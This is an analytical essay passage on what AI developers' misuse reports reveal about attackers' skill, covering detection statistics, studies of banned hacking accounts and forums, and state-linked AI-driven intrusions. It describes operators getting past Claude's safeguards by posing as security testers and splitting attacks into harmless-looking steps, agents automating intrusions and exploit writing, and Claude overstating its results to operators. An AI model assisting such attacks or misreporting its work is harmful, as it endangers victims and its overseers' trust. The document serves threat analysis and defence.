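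These pressures make the reports' overall bias hard to predict. An AI company gains much more from a story about stopping a dangerous person than from one in which its model helped someone do great damage before anybody noticed, so the reports would tend to leave out the most successful attackers. But Anthropic has published accounts of several break-ins in which attackers had already taken large amounts of data, so embarrassment doesn't always stop a company from publishing a case.

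### What a clean record can rule out

Suppose a company has never caught anyone of the kind it fears, and we want to know how many such people could still be using its model. Let N be the number of users, p the share of them who are of this kind, and d the probability that the company catches a given one of them. On average, the company will catch Npd such people. If p is small and each catch is independent of the others, the chance that it catches nobody is about exp(−Npd).

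For example, if the model has 100 million users and one in ten million is the kind of attacker feared, there are ten such attackers. With a one-in-ten chance of catching each, the company should expect to catch one. Its chance of catching none is exp(−1), or about 37%, so it would be unsurprising if the company reported none.

A common standard is to rule out a number of users only if the chance of a clean record with that many would be 5% or less. Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, this requires Npd to be at least 3. A clean record therefore rules out only numbers above about 3/d such users.

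| Chance of catching each person (d) | Number that a clean record leaves possible (3/d) | As a share of 100 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | About 3 | 1 in 30 million |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 in 17 million |
| 0.1 | 30 | 1 in 3.3 million |
| 0.01 | 300 | 1 in 330,000 |

The formula is slightly cautious. If five such people existed and the company had a 50% chance of catching each, it would miss all five only about 3% of the time, so catching none would already be evidence against there being five.

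The limit of 3/d doesn't depend on N. A clean record among a billion users implies a smaller share of dangerous people than a clean record among a million, but it leaves the same number of them possible. For catastrophic harm, the number matters more than the share. Thirty undetected scammers would hardly affect the amount of fraud in the world, but if 30 people each had a 1% chance of killing 10,000, the expected harm would be 3,000 deaths.

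People outside the company can conclude even less, because they see only what it publishes. If the company catches half of the people it fears and publishes one in five of those cases, each such person has a 0.1 chance of appearing in a report. If the company found no cases, it could then rule out there being more than 6 such people, but outsiders who saw no cases in its public reports could only rule out there being more than 30.

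The calculation also assumes that the company doesn't miss everyone for the same reason. Suppose there is a 20% chance that all the feared users have found a route it can't see, such as a reseller that keeps no data. The chance of a clean record is then at least 20% however many there are, so the company can never reach the 5% standard.

d probably differs between the two tiers. If a developer catches half of the novices who seek a weapon but only one in fifty expert teams, the same clean record is consistent with up to 6 novices and up to 150 teams. There are probably far fewer than 150 such teams in the world, so the record would be almost no evidence about them.

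### What the reports can still test

Misuse reports can confirm that a tier of attackers exists much more easily than they can refute it. The biases affect which cases appear and how many, but they can't add imaginary ones. A single well-documented novice who spent months using a model to work toward a weapon would prove that such people exist. If the company had a one-in-ten chance of catching each of them, the best estimate would be that there were about ten, although the evidence would be compatible with anything from one to more than 50.

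This only works if investigators know enough about the person. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told *The New York Times* that nobody announces a plan to kill everyone with a biological weapon. *The Next Web* reported that in one of the company's most worrying biological cases, he did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon. A case like that proves that the researchers exist but does not establish their purpose, which is the part of the assumption that most needs testing.

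Even a clean record should change some people's minds. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that there are ten dangerous users or none. If the company has a one-in-ten chance of catching each, a clean record should lower that person's belief in the ten from 50% to about 26%. If the chance is one in two, the belief should fall to about 0.1%. The reports can therefore test the tiers to some extent, but they do so badly when detection is poor, and outsiders don't know how poor it is.

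Trends within one company's data can also be informative, because a constant bias affects early and late figures alike. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) gave risk scores to 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The share with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. They had picked accounts with enough detail to analyze, and they acknowledged that better detection might explain part of the increase.

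Changes in detection and selection could explain the whole trend only if a risky account's chance of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, had risen about two and a half times. That is a lot for six months, so the trend is probably at least partly real. It concerns ordinary hackers rather than people who could cause a catastrophe, but a company would want to know if its users were becoming riskier.

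Finally, a threshold that could not be revised in light of any evidence would be hard to defend, because safeguards have downsides. Filters that block dangerous biology, for example, also block some legitimate biologists. Someone who treats the tiers as planning assumptions can reply that they could be revised using tests of how much a model helps novices, but those tests don't measure whether anyone wants the help.

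The frameworks would be easier to test if they included numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave OpenAI 0% for stating its risk tolerance as a quantified severity multiplied by a quantified probability. If a framework doesn't specify how many capable and malicious novices to expect, no number of cases, including zero, can contradict it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* recommends modeling each risk from specific scenarios and separating the harm expected without AI from the harm that AI adds. Misuse reports could supply some of the figures, particularly for hacking. Dam engineers similarly estimate the thousand-year flood from records of smaller floods, though they have much better records.

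### Proposals for better reports

As a basic improvement, developers could publish the totals from which their cases come. *Deviant Machines* (2026), a paper about misbehavior by AI systems, borrows the criminologists' term "dark figure" for incidents that never enter the record. It argues that a good reporting system would count the cases that developers contained as well as the failures. The same reasoning applies to human attackers, since a novice who gave up after two refusals is also evidence about novices.

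Anthropic has published one figure of this kind. It searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. This gives readers a sense of proportion that the five selected biological cases could not, although the company did not say how many of the 35 had dual-use potential. Repeating the search every few months with the same method would show how the number changes over time.

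Denominators would be more useful with an estimate of d. Companies could get one by hiring testers to act like the novices and experts in their frameworks and counting how many the investigators caught. Testers may not behave like real attackers, but even a rough estimate would distinguish a clean record consistent with 6 undetected people from one consistent with 300.

Guru and colleagues had Claude grade each actor's technical sophistication from their prompts and use of tools. The grade considered the expertise the task required, the actor's own skill, and whether the tools were custom-made. Other companies could adopt a similar grade, but it combines what the person knows with how difficult the work is. To test the tiers, a report would need to rate the person's skill separately from what they achieved with the model, and give some of the evidence for the rating.

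Common formats would let readers combine reports from different companies. Guru and colleagues used MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of attack techniques, and found it had no entries for an AI agent that runs a whole attack on its own. *FLARE-AI* (2026), which studied how developers handle reports of flaws in their models, found little sign that developers share these reports with competitors and no common machine-readable format. The Paris Peace Forum (2026) has started an initiative to document AI misuse in cyberspace and plans a first mapping report for November 2026.

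Companies and governments already have some private channels for sharing information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response* distinguishes sharing information about threats and weaknesses from incident reporting, which usually goes one way, from companies to an authority. Hersman's *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center to bring such information together and describes legal and practical obstacles to sharing it.

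Legal duties to report are narrow. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But *Deviant Machines* found that nearly all the incidents it examined appeared to fall outside the law's definition. A misuse attempt that a developer stopped early might also fall outside it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) credited Anthropic with comprehensive misuse reports but found no information about a framework for reporting serious incidents.

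If outsiders could read the case files, they could check the companies' judgments. As Maier pointed out, Anthropic released technical traces of the attacks but no full logs or conversations. Twitter's archive of underlying data made this kind of check possible. The company had attributed 228 accounts to Russia, but linked them to Venezuela after an independent researcher noticed an inconsistency. Chat logs are more sensitive than tweets because they may contain victims' data or dangerous biological information, so AI companies couldn't simply post them online. But they could let a few vetted researchers read the logs under confidentiality rules and publish their own ratings of the attackers' skill.

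## How skill is distributed among known attackers

The safety frameworks describe novice and expert attackers, the two ends of a range. Real attackers might cluster at those ends, be spread along the whole range, or be good at one part of an attack and poor at another, like the people whose logs Talos read. Finding out requires comparing many attackers rather than citing a few striking cases, because a company that has banned enough accounts can find an example of almost any kind of attacker. Anthropic attempted such a comparison in June 2026 with 832 of the accounts it had banned for malicious hacking.

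### The 832 accounts

Guru and colleagues started with accounts that Anthropic's automated safeguards or investigators had identified between March 2025 and March 2026. They kept the accounts with enough detail about the person's activity and summarized each one. They then matched the methods in the summaries to entries in MITRE ATT&CK, the catalog of attack techniques.

The catalog has 14 tactics, which are an attacker's goals, such as getting into a network, avoiding detection or stealing data. Under each tactic it lists techniques for reaching the goal, such as phishing to get into a network. The accounts produced 13,873 matches, covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques. A match may mean that Claude carried out the technique on a victim's computer, or only that it wrote some code for it.

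| What attackers used Claude for | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 55.9% |
| Weakening security defenses | 54.9% |
| Moving between computers inside a network | 6.5% |

Most people, then, wanted help preparing an attack, and few used Claude to find their way around a network they had already entered. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues thought that five years ago this breadth might have suggested a mature, well-funded operation. That seems to overstate the skill involved, because a single password-stealing program that hides itself, switches off antivirus software, copies files and sends them out uses at least four techniques, and beginners have been able to buy such programs for years.

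Each account also got a risk score from 0 to 100, the sum of three parts: the attacker's threat profile, how much the model contributed to the harm, and the actual or possible impact. Security teams more often multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero in any of them makes the risk zero. Guru and colleagues preferred adding because they wanted to catch people such as a malware writer with a working program but no known victims. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score shows how concerning a case is but doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

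The average score was 46.8. The 54 accounts that used Claude to move around inside networks averaged 56.4, and no other technique was as good a sign of a high score. Such work also became somewhat more common. Between the first and second halves of the year, the use of Claude to list a system's user accounts rose 8.9% and its use for automated data theft rose 6.2%, while phishing fell 8.6%. Some of the people doing the more advanced work had low or middling skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, cites this as evidence that AI can now do the work that follows a break-in for people who couldn't do it themselves.

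These shifts are small compared with the rise in the share of accounts that scored medium or higher, from 33% to 56%. The median number of techniques didn't change. So the rise probably came largely from other parts of the score, such as how much of each task Claude did, but the published figures don't separate those parts.

### Skill and orchestration

Guru and colleagues concluded that the line between low-risk and high-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration." If they are right, a novice with a good system of agents would be more dangerous than an expert without one. The division between novices and experts would then matter less than the frameworks assume, at least for hacking.

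Anthropic found that attackers' skill was only weakly related to the other parts of their risk score. The score included a skill grade, so Anthropic removed it to avoid comparing skill with itself. The correlation between the grade and the rest of the score was 0.28, on a scale where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect match. Differences in skill accounted for only about 8% of the differences in the rest of the score. Removing the grade also left the six highest-scoring accounts in the same order. The least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average, compared with about 20 for the most skilled.

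The correlation is hard to interpret because the skill grade is probably quite inaccurate. Anthropic calculated the scores from people's activity on Claude, its own classifiers and threat intelligence, which probably revealed little about anyone's training or earlier work. Random errors make a relationship look weaker than it is. If half the variation in both the grade and the score were random noise, a true correlation of 0.56 would appear as 0.28. But the errors may not be random. An expert who gives an agent a short instruction reveals little expertise, while a beginner may get credit for a custom tool that Claude built.

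The unchanged order at the top is even weaker evidence, because removing a part with a small weight from a summed score will leave the ranking much the same whether or not skilled people do more damage.

The half of the claim about orchestration has a different problem. The score very likely includes orchestration already, since one of its three parts is the model's contribution to the harm, and an agent that runs an attack contributes more than a chatbot that corrects a script. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the score before testing it, but they reported no similar test for orchestration. They could hardly have run one with the ATT&CK data, because the catalog has no entry for orchestration.

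Their main evidence is a single case, the suspected state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in November 2025. It got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, though several low-risk accounts had used more. The group stood out because it used a system that let Claude Code run ordinary hacking tools, look at the results and choose the next step. Designing that system took technical skill. Guru and colleagues expect low-skilled people to be able to build and run such systems too, but the people in their best example so far of orchestration replacing skill seem to have been highly skilled themselves.

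There were also very few high-risk attackers to compare. The telecommunications company Verizon analyzed 793 banned accounts, shared by Anthropic, for its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*. Less than 1% of them, or at most seven accounts, were in the top two of the four risk categories, so almost all of the rise over the year must have been from low to medium risk. Seven accounts are too few to establish what generally separates the most dangerous attackers from the rest, although orchestration is a reasonable guess.

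The study is less informative about the two groups in the frameworks than its size suggests. We can't infer from averages for the least and most skilled accounts how many accounts were at each end. The selection of accounts probably also left out some of the least and most skilled attackers. A beginner who gave up after two refusals would not have left enough detail to analyze, and neither would an expert who needed Claude for one narrow problem. The sample would therefore tend to make skill look more concentrated in the middle than it really is.

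### Evidence from break-ins

Unlike Anthropic, Verizon could compare what attackers asked for with what happened to victims. To find out whether AI was leading people to unusual techniques, its analysts counted the malicious programs and hacking tools already known to use each technique in Anthropic's data. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known program or none.

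So attackers mostly wanted help with things that plenty of existing software could do. This agrees with the developers' descriptions of familiar work done faster, but it doesn't rule out a gain for novices, because a technique can be common among criminals and still be too hard for a particular person. Verizon thought AI was both speeding up well-known techniques and bringing some of them within reach of less sophisticated attackers, but added that this might be out of date by the time anyone read it.

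Phishing made up 44% of the break-in methods that people asked Claude to help with. Yet its share of actual breaches stayed at 16%, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which draws on more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries. Verizon suspected that AI had improved inexperienced groups' English without making their messages more successful against organizations. The number of phishing breaches could still have grown if every kind of attack had become more common at the same rate. But Mandiant saw email phishing fall from 14% of the break-ins it investigated in 2024 to 6% in 2025, which is not what one would expect if poor English had been the main thing holding novices back.

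Attacks on software flaws, however, rose from 20% to 31% of breaches in Verizon's data, and they were the second most common way of breaking in among the requests to Claude. AI may well have contributed to the rise, but victims had also become slower to repair their systems. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to use. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full repair rose from 32 days to 43. An attacker with the same skill and tools would therefore have found more unrepaired flaws.

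Mandiant was blunter than Verizon. It did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI," and it attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to basic human and systemic failures. Most of Mandiant's customers presumably have something worth stealing and some security in place, so amateurs may be underrepresented in its cases. Its finding is still important because its investigators work backwards from the damage, whereas AI developers start from users' conversations with their models.

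Other security companies describe a bigger change. News Times' *AI related data breaches surging, Verizon report says* (2026) quotes the security firm CrowdStrike as writing that attacks by adversaries using AI rose 89% in 2025, and that AI had "elevated less sophisticated threat actors and amplified the most advanced ones." ASIS International's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) reports that IBM found attackers had used AI in one in four breaches over the past year, 56% more than in IBM's previous study. These figures and Mandiant's can all be correct, because attackers can use AI in a breach without needing it. If an intruder guessed a weak password and then ran malware written by a model, the breach would count toward IBM's total, but Mandiant would still attribute it to the weak password.

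Neither figure measures skill, and neither do official crime statistics. The FBI received more than 22,000 complaints about fraud involving AI in 2025, with reported losses of over $893 million, according to *All the Pieces Matter!* (Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues, 2026). These numbers show that the fraud is common, but they come from victims, who rarely know who deceived them, let alone whether that person could have done it without a model.

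### The firewall attacker

Outside the AI developers' reports, the closest thing to a measurement of skill comes from Amazon. In February 2026, its security researchers described a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a very small group, who had broken into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) rates the attacker's skill as low to medium. Some coverage, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian Cyber Threat Actor Uses GenAI to Compromise Fortinet Firewalls* (2026), shortened this to "low-skilled."

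The break-ins were simple. The attacker looked for FortiGate firewalls, a common brand, whose login pages were open to the internet, and tried passwords that people often reuse. None of the accounts required a second login step. The attacker had help with everything else from at least two commercial AI services, which wrote the tools, planned the attacks with time estimates for each step, and suggested what to do inside a victim's network. Once, the attacker gave a service the full layout of a network, along with working passwords, and asked for a plan to reach the remaining systems.

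AWS could judge the attacker's skill unusually well because the attacker had left plans, code and notes on a server that anyone could open. The notes recorded repeated failures. The AI's commands were technically accurate, but they failed when the target had been patched or ran a different operating system than planned. The attacker couldn't adapt an exploit or work out why one had failed, and moved on to easier victims. In one of the final assessments, the attacker described a victim's main systems as "well-protected."

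This case supports Anthropic's view. The attacker stole the complete password databases of several organizations and targeted their backup servers, as ransomware gangs often do before they encrypt everything. Amazon thought an operation of this size would once have required a much larger and more skilled team. The number of tools alone would normally have suggested a group of developers.

The campaign gives at least as much support to Talos's view that existing skill limits what people can do with AI. The attacker could already run standard hacking tools, so they were not a complete beginner, and AI didn't make up for the skills they lacked when a target was difficult. OpenAI's High level for hacking is partly about automating operations against reasonably well-protected targets, and by that standard the campaign failed, however many firewalls it reached. But the attacker was using the models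 of January 2026, and agents have since become better at getting past unexpected obstacles.

### What criminals write to each other

All the evidence so far concerns people who got far enough to be noticed. To find the others, researchers have to look where beginners gather, which is often on forums. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched the University of Cambridge's collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. Using AI-related terms, they found 97,895 relevant discussions between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers analyzed about 3,200 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. The team later added data up to July 10, 2026.

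In their account, hacking forums have had roughly two tiers since the 1990s. A small core of skilled people makes the tools, and a much larger group of "skids," short for script kiddies, uses them without really understanding them. Since the 2000s the skilled people have increasingly sold services instead of tools, so customers today need even less knowledge. The distinction between novices and experts is therefore real, but novices have always been able to buy access to experts' abilities.

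That history helps explain the main result of Hughes and colleagues' study, that beginners got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts were easier and worked better. People who could already program saved time, mostly on ordinary programming. One user warned that without a basic understanding of code "you won't know what part of the code broke." The researchers found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new software flaw. They also thought the AI companies' safeguards were working to some extent. After late 2024, forum members complained that ways around them usually lasted a week or less.

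Outside evidence differs most from what the developers say on this point. Guru and colleagues saw low-skilled people moving on to advanced work inside networks in late 2025 and early 2026. Over much the same months, Hughes and colleagues saw beginners complaining that they couldn't get anything useful. They noticed a change from January 2026, when Claude became a normal coding tool among forum users. One new kind of post came from people who had finished a piece of software with AI and then found that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues treat this as another disappointment, but it might equally mean that building the software was no longer the hard part, at least for some of them.

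Hughes and colleagues base much of their case on what was missing from the forums. They argue that if AI had really made beginners more capable, the forums would be full of tutorials, shared prompts and new products, as they were after earlier innovations. This is a sensible argument, but AI may be an exception, because a person who can get help directly from Claude has less reason to buy a product or ask strangers for a tutorial. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a human, for example, others told them to use the AI companies' own agents. The researchers also note that they could see only open forums, and that invitation-only groups may behave differently.

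The researchers had an AI model sort the discussions, and it applied one label, for people whom AI had helped past an obstacle, 106 times. When the researchers read those cases, they found that this label and the other specific ones were almost always wrong, so they stopped relying on them. The model was fairly small and ran on their own computers. A stronger one might do much better, but someone would have to read a sample of the cases to find out.

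Sundriyal and colleagues studied fraud on Dread, a large dark web forum, following 50,761 accounts across nine communities. They arranged the communities by stage of fraud, from hacking and stolen card data through forged documents to attacks on banks and money laundering. Only 1,102 of the 373,024 posts and comments mentioned AI, and 62% of those were in the hacking community. The community about banks had three mentions and the one about laundering had five. Both communities are small, but they would have had about 19 and 33 mentions if people had mentioned AI equally often everywhere. A novice fraudster needs help both with making tools and with taking the money. Talking about AI is different from using it, but the pattern suggests that AI has interested people who do the first more than people who do the second.

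The Dread data also suggest dividing attackers by how many stages of fraud they take part in. About 72% of the accounts took part in only one stage, and just 89 were active in all three of the later stages and at least one of the earlier ones. Posting doesn't prove ability, but most of these people look like specialists, and very few seem to follow a fraud from beginning to end.

Mandiant found the same division of labor in its break-in investigations. One group gets into many organizations with simple tricks such as fake browser updates, then passes the access to another group that knows how to do serious damage. The median time between entry and handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the break-in.

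The people behind a ransomware attack that uses a fake update have different levels of skill. The person responsible for the fake update may know very little about networks and still be essential to an attack on a hospital, even without any help from AI. If AI agents took over that person's job, the group that deploys the ransomware could attack more hospitals with fewer partners, without anyone involved becoming more skilled.

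## What AI has added for skilled attackers

Highly skilled attackers are rare in all of these data, so individual cases are better evidence of what AI has done for them than averages are. In 2024, state-linked hackers mostly asked chatbots for research, translations and small pieces of code. Between November 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and Google described five operations in which a model seems to have done much more. Hardly anyone doubts that AI can make skilled attackers faster, but people disagree about whether it has let any of them do something they couldn't do before.

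### Agents that carried out most of an attack

In November 2025 Anthropic reported on GTG-1002, which it judged with high confidence to be a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used Claude Code that September to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude they worked for a security firm and were testing defenses, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless.

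Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators stepped in at four to six points in each attack, for example to approve the move from studying a network to breaking into it, or to decide which data to take. The group succeeded in only a handful of cases. Claude sometimes exaggerated its results by reporting passwords that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its output.

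Operators who did only 10 to 20% of the steps could have run five to ten times as many attacks if every step had taken a person equally long. But Anthropic did not explain how it counted the steps, and they range from scanning a thousand addresses, which takes patience, to choosing the right target, which may take years of experience.

Many security researchers were skeptical. Kevin Beaumont complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, so other defenders could not look for the same attackers. He also expected existing defenses to catch the free, widely available tools the group used. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that models would obey attackers so reliably when other users got refusals and nonsense. Anthropic first announced that the attack made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, often several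 per second.

Anthropic has answered some of this criticism in later publications. In its September 2026 report, it included indicators for several groups and wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. Free attack frameworks now provide much of the same functionality. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a similar case, in which a suspected Chinese group had used publicly available agents against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. The agents kept a record of what they had found and used it to choose their next tool.

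There is therefore little doubt now that agents can do most of the steps in an intrusion. The 80 to 90% figure still depends on Anthropic's word, and the company did not return to it in September. Even if the figure is right, it describes a productivity gain. A state that could have assigned more hackers used fewer, with ordinary tools, and broke into a few targets.

### A zero-day probably made with AI

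Running standard tools against 30 organizations takes labor, but finding a flaw nobody else knows about has usually taken an expert. That is why the zero-day Google reported in May 2026 attracted so much attention. The flaw, in a popular free program for managing computers over the web, let an intruder who had a valid password skip the second login step.

Older bug-finding programs tend to miss flaws like this because they look for crashes and unsafe handling of data. Here the software ran as written, but its developer had included an exception that contradicted the login rule. Google Threat Intelligence Group thinks language models are increasingly good at detecting such contradictions because they can infer what a developer meant the code to do.

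Google believes a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the attack, but the evidence that it helped write the attack is stronger. The script would have shown the same signs of AI if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model for the code, so how much the people contributed is largely unknown.

Google called them prominent criminals who had joined forces to plan a mass attack, so they were not beginners. Google told the program's maker about the flaw and may have stopped the attack before it began. But SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the criminals made errors that would probably have interfered with the attack. The case strongly supports the claim that AI can help make a zero-day, but it is weak evidence that these criminals could use one effectively.

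State hackers did the same kind of research more methodically. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, the North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether attacks on them worked. Google thought managing so many flaws and attacks would be impractical without AI. Other hackers experimented with giving a model a library of more than 85,000 real flaws so that it would read code more like an experienced hacker. A Chinese platform had gathered the flaws between 2010 and 2016. A beginner would probably not know that this library existed or why it might help.

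### Malware that agents kept rebuilding

The Russian espionage group GTG-20006 needed even less instruction. Public reporting links it to Midnight Blizzard, which the US government considers part of Russia's foreign intelligence service and blames for the 2020 attack through the software company SolarWinds. That attack reached several American government departments two years before ChatGPT was released.

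Anthropic found that the group had attacked or planned to attack more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The hackers were especially interested in drones. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts and stole a complete software kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built. They also took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa, and compromised at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi to reach particular guests. Microsoft had described the hotel method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's report, which supports that part of the account.

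The group used AI at every stage, from listing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. Some scheduled jobs, such as renewing stolen access, ran without human involvement. A person still chose each target and otherwise mainly adjusted the agents' instructions.

Most of this is familiar espionage done with less labor, except possibly for how the group maintained its malware. Spies have to rebuild malware once security products recognize it. GTG-20006's agents checked whether any product had recognized the group's malware and, if so, changed and retested it until none did.

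Attackers have long rebuilt malware, but doing it quickly enough could let them keep a working version almost all the time. Suppose defenders take ten days to recognize each new version. If the spies then need five days to rebuild it, they lack a working program a third of the time, compared with less than 1% of the time if they need only an hour. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden onto defenders, though it wrote that attackers could outpace them "at least in theory." It gave no figures for how long the malware stayed hidden, so it is hard to know whether the group had gained lasting access that it could not have had before, or had just saved its programmers some tedious work.

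### The Hunan group's search for flaws

The evidence that AI gave skilled attackers more than speed is strongest for GTG-10007. Anthropic described it as an espionage operation by Chinese-speaking people who probably lived in Changsha, Hunan. Anthropic did not link them to a particular state agency, although some of the material they collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence.

The group targeted about 50 organizations around the world. It took students' personal data from an education technology company, got into a retailer's working systems, and took names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also had 13 AI agents running on a schedule to gather public material about foreign militaries.

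The group also ran an ongoing search for unknown flaws. Its agents examined software, guessed where it might be weak, wrote attacks and tested them on copies in the group's lab. They could keep working while the group's members were away. Their main target was a major security product of the type organizations use to detect intruders, and they found several previously unknown flaws in it. They also produced working attacks on several families of network and security equipment. One line of research yielded more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

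For comparison, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google counted an average of eight zero-day attacks a month in 2025 and 22 in August 2026. These numbers measure something different, because Google counted flaws that attackers used, whereas the Hunan group's dozen were only possible flaws and the group itself did the testing. Models also produce many attacks that do not work, and Markovic quotes a complaint about a flood of them. Anthropic did not name the security product, so outsiders can't check with its maker.

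The August figure may still be a sign that more attackers are doing this kind of research. If zero-day attacks had occurred independently at the 2025 rate, the chance of 22 or more in one month would have been about one in 30,000. The attacks are not independent, because one group may use several flaws together, and investigators may have become better at detecting attacks. But Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes from such statistics that AI is measurably changing how fast people find and exploit flaws, and which types they find.

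It is less clear what the Hunan group gained from its discoveries. Anthropic saw the group try to attack the same equipment it had researched, belonging to several governments, but did not report that these attempts succeeded. In some intrusions, the group got in through weak or stolen passwords and exposed control panels. Its members took a more active part once inside a network, but they did this hands-on work only against victims in China, which is odd for foreign espionage. Perhaps they were practicing, or the foreign targets were harder.

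Anthropic thinks two shortages used to limit hacking: too few working attacks on software flaws, and too few people skilled enough to use them. The Hunan group appears to have used AI agents to ease the first shortage. Agents used this way would mainly give an established intelligence service with its own specialists more speed and volume, but they would let a team without such specialists produce working attacks it could not produce before.

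### From a patch to an attack without a person

Attackers can exploit a flaw even after a company has published a patch for it. They compare the old code with the new to work out what was wrong, then attack users who have not installed the fix. Skilled hackers have done this by hand for many years. On November 16, 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that someone had automated the process.

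*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes exploit_agent, a framework found on an exposed server and connected to several AI models. The framework continuously compared popular web applications before and after each patch. When it identified a likely flaw, it wrote an attack and ran it without waiting for a person. As of two months earlier, Google had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous system of this kind on real targets.

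The server also held data stolen from victims, and the operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. The data do not prove that exploit_agent worked well, because the server also contained scripts for guessing passwords and for other ordinary methods, and the operator may have used those to steal some or all of the data. According to Markovic, a comment in the settings described the project as a "pilot."

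The operator's skill is also uncertain. The comments were in Russian, and one was an instruction to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat" when setting up the framework. This sounds like a coding assistant's advice to its user, so a model may have built part of the framework. The operator could have been an expert using a model to save time, or someone who did not fully understand what it produced.

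Only the steps from patch to attack happened without humans, though press accounts emphasized their absence. Somebody still had to set up the framework and pay for or steal access to the models. *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'* (Mancini, 2026) reports that Google put the overall threat at "Stage 5," in which AI carries out several stages of an attack and at least one person is involved. Google's John Hultquist said the attacks did not use "groundbreaking methods" but exploited unfixed flaws much faster and on a larger scale.

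Speed matters because attackers need to strike before their victims fix the flaw. Riley describes two flaws in PaperCut, a program for managing printers. Security researchers used language models to produce working attacks within a day of the flaws becoming public. Four days after the announcement, a campaign that probably also relied on models began to hit hundreds of organizations. The median repair time in Verizon's data is 43 days, so someone who needs six weeks to write an attack would find about half of the victims protected, while someone who needs four days would find nearly all of them vulnerable.

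Other skilled groups are using agents for parts of their work. One attacker used a free framework during an intrusion in the American aerospace sector, and a group linked to China was building its own, probably for espionage. The FBI warned on November 13 that attackers had been using another framework, ARTEX, since at least August against targets that included banks, hospitals and government bodies. Google's analysts, quoted by Markovic, found that these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Current agents may therefore help expert criminals more than expert spies, because an extortionist who needs only a few hours can accept that risk, while a spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for two years usually can't.

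### A new flaw, a new technique and a new capability

Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that none of the operations in its report "depended on some entirely novel technique that defenders have never seen." The same report also describes previously unknown flaws tied to the Hunan group, and the WordPress flaw that the French-speaking hacktivist used. Both statements can be true because "new" can refer to a flaw, a technique or a capability.

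A flaw is a mistake in a particular product, while a technique is a general method of attack. A burglar who discovers that one brand of window doesn't lock properly has found a new flaw, but climbing through a window is an old technique. MITRE's catalog similarly treats attacking a flaw in an internet-facing program as one technique, whether or not the flaw was already known. The hacktivist's break-ins depended on a new flaw but not on a new technique, so they don't contradict Anthropic's statement.

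A capability is new if the attacker didn't have it before, even if many others did. A beginner who learns a twenty-year-old trick has therefore gained a new capability. Finding a hundredth zero-day doesn't extend an expert's abilities, though it may put other people in more danger than the beginner's trick does.

| Case | New flaw? | New technique? | Capability new to the attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
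| GTG-1002 | None reported | Only in the use of agents | Probably not |
| Criminals with a zero-day, May 2026 | Yes | No | Unknown |
| GTG-20006 | Perhaps, in camera-streaming services | No, apart from automation | Perhaps, in keeping malware hidden |
| GTG-10007 | Yes, by the group's own tests | No, apart from automation | Plausible, but depends on who did the research |
| exploit_agent | No, recently patched flaws | No, apart from automation | Unknown |

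Investigators can often recognize a new flaw by examining the software, and they can compare a technique with a catalog of known ones. The answers in the last column are the least certain because they depend on the attackers' past, and only the two state groups have much of a record.

### Which of these the expert tier means

The expert tier is based on AI giving attackers a capability that is new to them. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the clearest example, because the model supplies expertise that the team lacks but other people already have.

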